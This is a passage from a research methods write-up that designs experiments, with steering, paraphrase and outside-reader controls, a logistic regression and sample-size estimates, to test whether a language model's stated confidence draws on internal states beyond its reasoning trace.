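The copy becomes informative when it is given the trace as a quotation in a user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tend to be more confident in answers that appear as their own replies, so the original and the copy may differ in confidence for this reason alone. The fairest test of internal access therefore compares the copy with the unrelated model on the same prompt, so that only their weights differ.

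#### Changing the doubt and keeping the text

The experiment also needs a condition that changes the model's internal confidence state while leaving the trace unchanged. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* used steering to change Gemma's stated confidence, but repeating this with a reasoning model wouldn't separate the explanations, because the model's confidence state could come entirely from reading the trace.

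The researcher should therefore change the model's doubt about the fact rather than its finished judgement. To do this, the researcher can find pairs of questions that other models answer correctly equally often, but for which this model always gives the same answer to one question and varies its answer to the other. The difference between the model's hidden states at the end of the two questions, averaged over all pairs, gives a direction for doubt specific to this model. The researcher adds this direction to the hidden states at the question, feeds the model its original trace and answer token by token, and then asks for its confidence.

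Three further runs would help to interpret any change:

- The researcher adds a random direction that disturbs the model's next-token probabilities equally. Ferrara recommends matching this effect, because a random direction of the same length usually does less damage.
- The researcher transplants a state from another question with a similar level of doubt, which controls for disruption from the swap itself.
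- The researcher adds a matching doubt to the prompt, such as a remark that many people get this question wrong. Outside readers see this remark too, so their confidence should fall, whereas the internal change can't affect them.

If adding the doubt direction lowers the model's confidence, subtracting it raises confidence, and the random direction hardly changes confidence, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

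### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for pure versions of the three explanations. "Copy" means the fresh copy, and "reader" means the unrelated model. Both receive the trace as quoted text.

| Condition | Self-reading | Internal access | Question-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace | Copy and reader identify wrong answers equally well | Copy does better, above all where the trace hides doubt | Copy does no better than it would from the question alone |
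| Paraphrased trace | Confidence barely changes, and the tie remains | Copy keeps any advantage that comes from the question and answer | Confidence barely changes |
| Another model's trace | Copy judges it as well as its own | The model that wrote the trace has the advantage | Copy gives much the same figure as for its own trace |
| No trace | Copy and reader tie | Copy keeps some advantage | Confidence barely changes |
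| Doubt altered, text fixed | Confidence barely changes | Confidence follows the alteration | Confidence barely changes |
| Several attempts at one question | Copy separates right from wrong attempts as well as the reader does | Copy separates them better if its doubt varies between attempts | Copy can't separate them |

Mixed results are likely, since a model may read its trace and also use hidden states that the trace doesn't express. A single statistic can measure how much the hidden states add.

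### The deciding statistic

The central question is whether the model's own confidence still helps to predict correctness once we know the question, the trace and the best outside reader's confidence. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct. A logistic regression can then estimate

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_Q Q + \beta_T T + \beta_R R + \beta_C C.$$

Here $Q$ describes the question, for instance by the share of other models that answer it correctly. $T$ is the score of a classifier trained on features of the trace, such as its length and hedges. $R$ is the reader's confidence, and $C$ is the model's own stated confidence. If $C$ contains no information beyond what is in the other three, $\beta_C$ should be zero.

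Kumaran and colleagues used a similar regression to predict when models would decline to answer. Along with confidence, they included each question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs, and ten numbers summarising the question's wording and topic. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other predictors. The same covariates would also work for predicting correctness, although a difficulty score from a single model may not reflect how difficult the questions are for other models.

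Ferrara proposes that a self-report should have to beat the best of several observers: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model, and a trained classifier. Ferrara's experiments used only the copy, which was enough because no self-report beat even that. But in a test of confidence, the copy can't count as an outside reader because it has the model's weights.

A positive $\beta_C$ might also just reflect the value of a second opinion, since two imperfect readers of the same trace usually predict correctness better than one. To check this, the researcher should rerun the regression, replacing $C$ with the confidence of another unrelated reader of equal skill. The model's own confidence is evidence of access to its internal states only if it improves the prediction more than this reader's confidence does.

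#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 4,000 questions of similar apparent difficulty. An outside reader has high confidence in half of the answers, 80% of which are correct, and low confidence in the other half, 40% of which are correct. The model's own confidence then splits each half into two equal groups.

| Reader's confidence | Model's confidence | Answers | Correct if the model adds nothing | Correct if the model adds something |
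|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1,000 | 800 | 840 |
| High | Low | 1,000 | 800 | 760 |
| Low | High | 1,000 | 400 | 440 |
| Low | Low | 1,000 | 400 | 360 |

The reader's confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.708, whether or not the model's confidence adds information. Combining the two leaves the AUROC at 0.708 if the model's confidence adds nothing, but raises it to 0.729 if it adds something. Here, that improvement of 0.02 means that among answers the reader can't tell apart, those with higher confidence from the model are correct 8 percentage points more often. A user deciding which answers to check might well find that useful.

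### How many questions the experiment needs

Suppose the copy and the reader have AUROCs near 0.85 and the true difference between them is 0.02. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, so the standard error can be at most 0.0071. The 270 questions in *Read Your Own Mind* gave a standard error of about 0.024, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of the two scores. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the experiment needs

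$$n \approx 270 \times \left(\frac{0.024}{0.0071}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}000.$$

The number of questions needed rises to about 4,000 if the correlation is 0.3 and falls to about 1,800 if it is 0.7. It also rises if the AUROCs are lower. A few thousand questions is therefore a reasonable plan.

The regression can be more sensitive, because it tests only what the model's stated confidence adds to the reader's estimate. With the pattern in the invented example, about 1,000 answers would be enough to detect a $\beta_C$ above zero. But it takes a larger sample to show that the model's confidence adds more than a second reader's estimate would, so the regression may not end up needing fewer answers.

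Noise in the stated confidence makes every effect harder to find. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and it crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers. Averaging the confidence from several requests would reduce this noise for all judges. Meyer and colleagues also had to correct errors in the benchmark's answers before calculating AUROC. Such errors matter most when a model makes few mistakes, because a handful of wrongly marked answers can then outweigh an AUROC difference of 0.02.

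If the copy and the reader tie, a non-significant result won't establish self-reading. Ferrara instead reports the largest effect the data still allow. With 3,000 questions and an observed difference of zero, the experiment could exclude an advantage above about 0.012, which would be much more informative than the tie in *Read Your Own Mind*.

### Controls that earlier comparisons lacked

Two models can have the same overall accuracy but know different things. For example, one may know Danish history and the other chemistry. The researcher should therefore match the reader's accuracy to the model's within each subject. The researcher should also have the model judge the reader's answers, so that general differences in judging ability cancel out.

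Questions on which models disagree are the most informative, but the outside reader shouldn't be one of the models used to find them, as it was in *Masked by Consensus*. The reader's own knowledge would then mislead it, and the tested model could outperform it without any private information. A separate panel of models should select the questions instead. Models agree on about 80% of factual questions, so finding 3,000 disagreements between two panel members would take about 15,000 questions.

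Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. The model could answer each question ten times in separate conversations, so that it can't see the confidence it stated earlier. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, it could. The researcher would then calculate the AUROC only from pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question. The question-based explanation predicts an AUROC of 0.5 for these pairs.

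Ten attempts at each of 3,000 questions don't amount to 30,000 independent observations, though. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty of a result by resampling whole questions, with all their attempts. Any classifier also needs separate questions for training and testing, because a classifier that has seen other attempts at a question could recognise the question instead of judging the new attempt. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) separates its questions this way.

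### Outcomes that would remain ambiguous

If the copy and the reader tie, the model may still have internal access. The trace may express all of the model's useful doubt, or the model's tendency to accept its own mistakes may cancel out its private information. If confidence still follows the alteration in the condition with altered doubt, the model has a direct route from its hidden states to its report, but that route doesn't improve its accuracy.

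If the advantage disappears with the paraphrase, the cause would be hard to identify. The model might interpret its own habitual phrases better than other readers do, or the original words might produce hidden states that the new ones don't. The paraphrase could also have removed a subtle sign of doubt that only the model had used.

If the model instead has the same advantage with and without its trace, then it has private information about the question or the answer, such as how well it learned the fact, but there is no evidence of a private estimate that develops during the reasoning. This could happen with trivia questions even if such an estimate exists for mathematics problems, so the experiment should include both.

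If the copy and its sibling perform equally well and both beat the unrelated model, that would suggest the useful information comes from their shared training. Most other readers would lack that information, but it wouldn't be specific to one model, since the sibling would have it too. Adding a second unrelated reader could show whether the first was unusually poor at the task.

Finally, the altered doubt might change the model's stated confidence while $\beta_C$ stays at zero, which would mean that the confidence depends on an internal state that doesn't help predict correctness. Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks readiness to commit more than correctness, which is a reason to expect this result. Asking each model whether it would give or withhold the answer would show whether its confidence carries private information about its behavior, even if it carries none about correctness.
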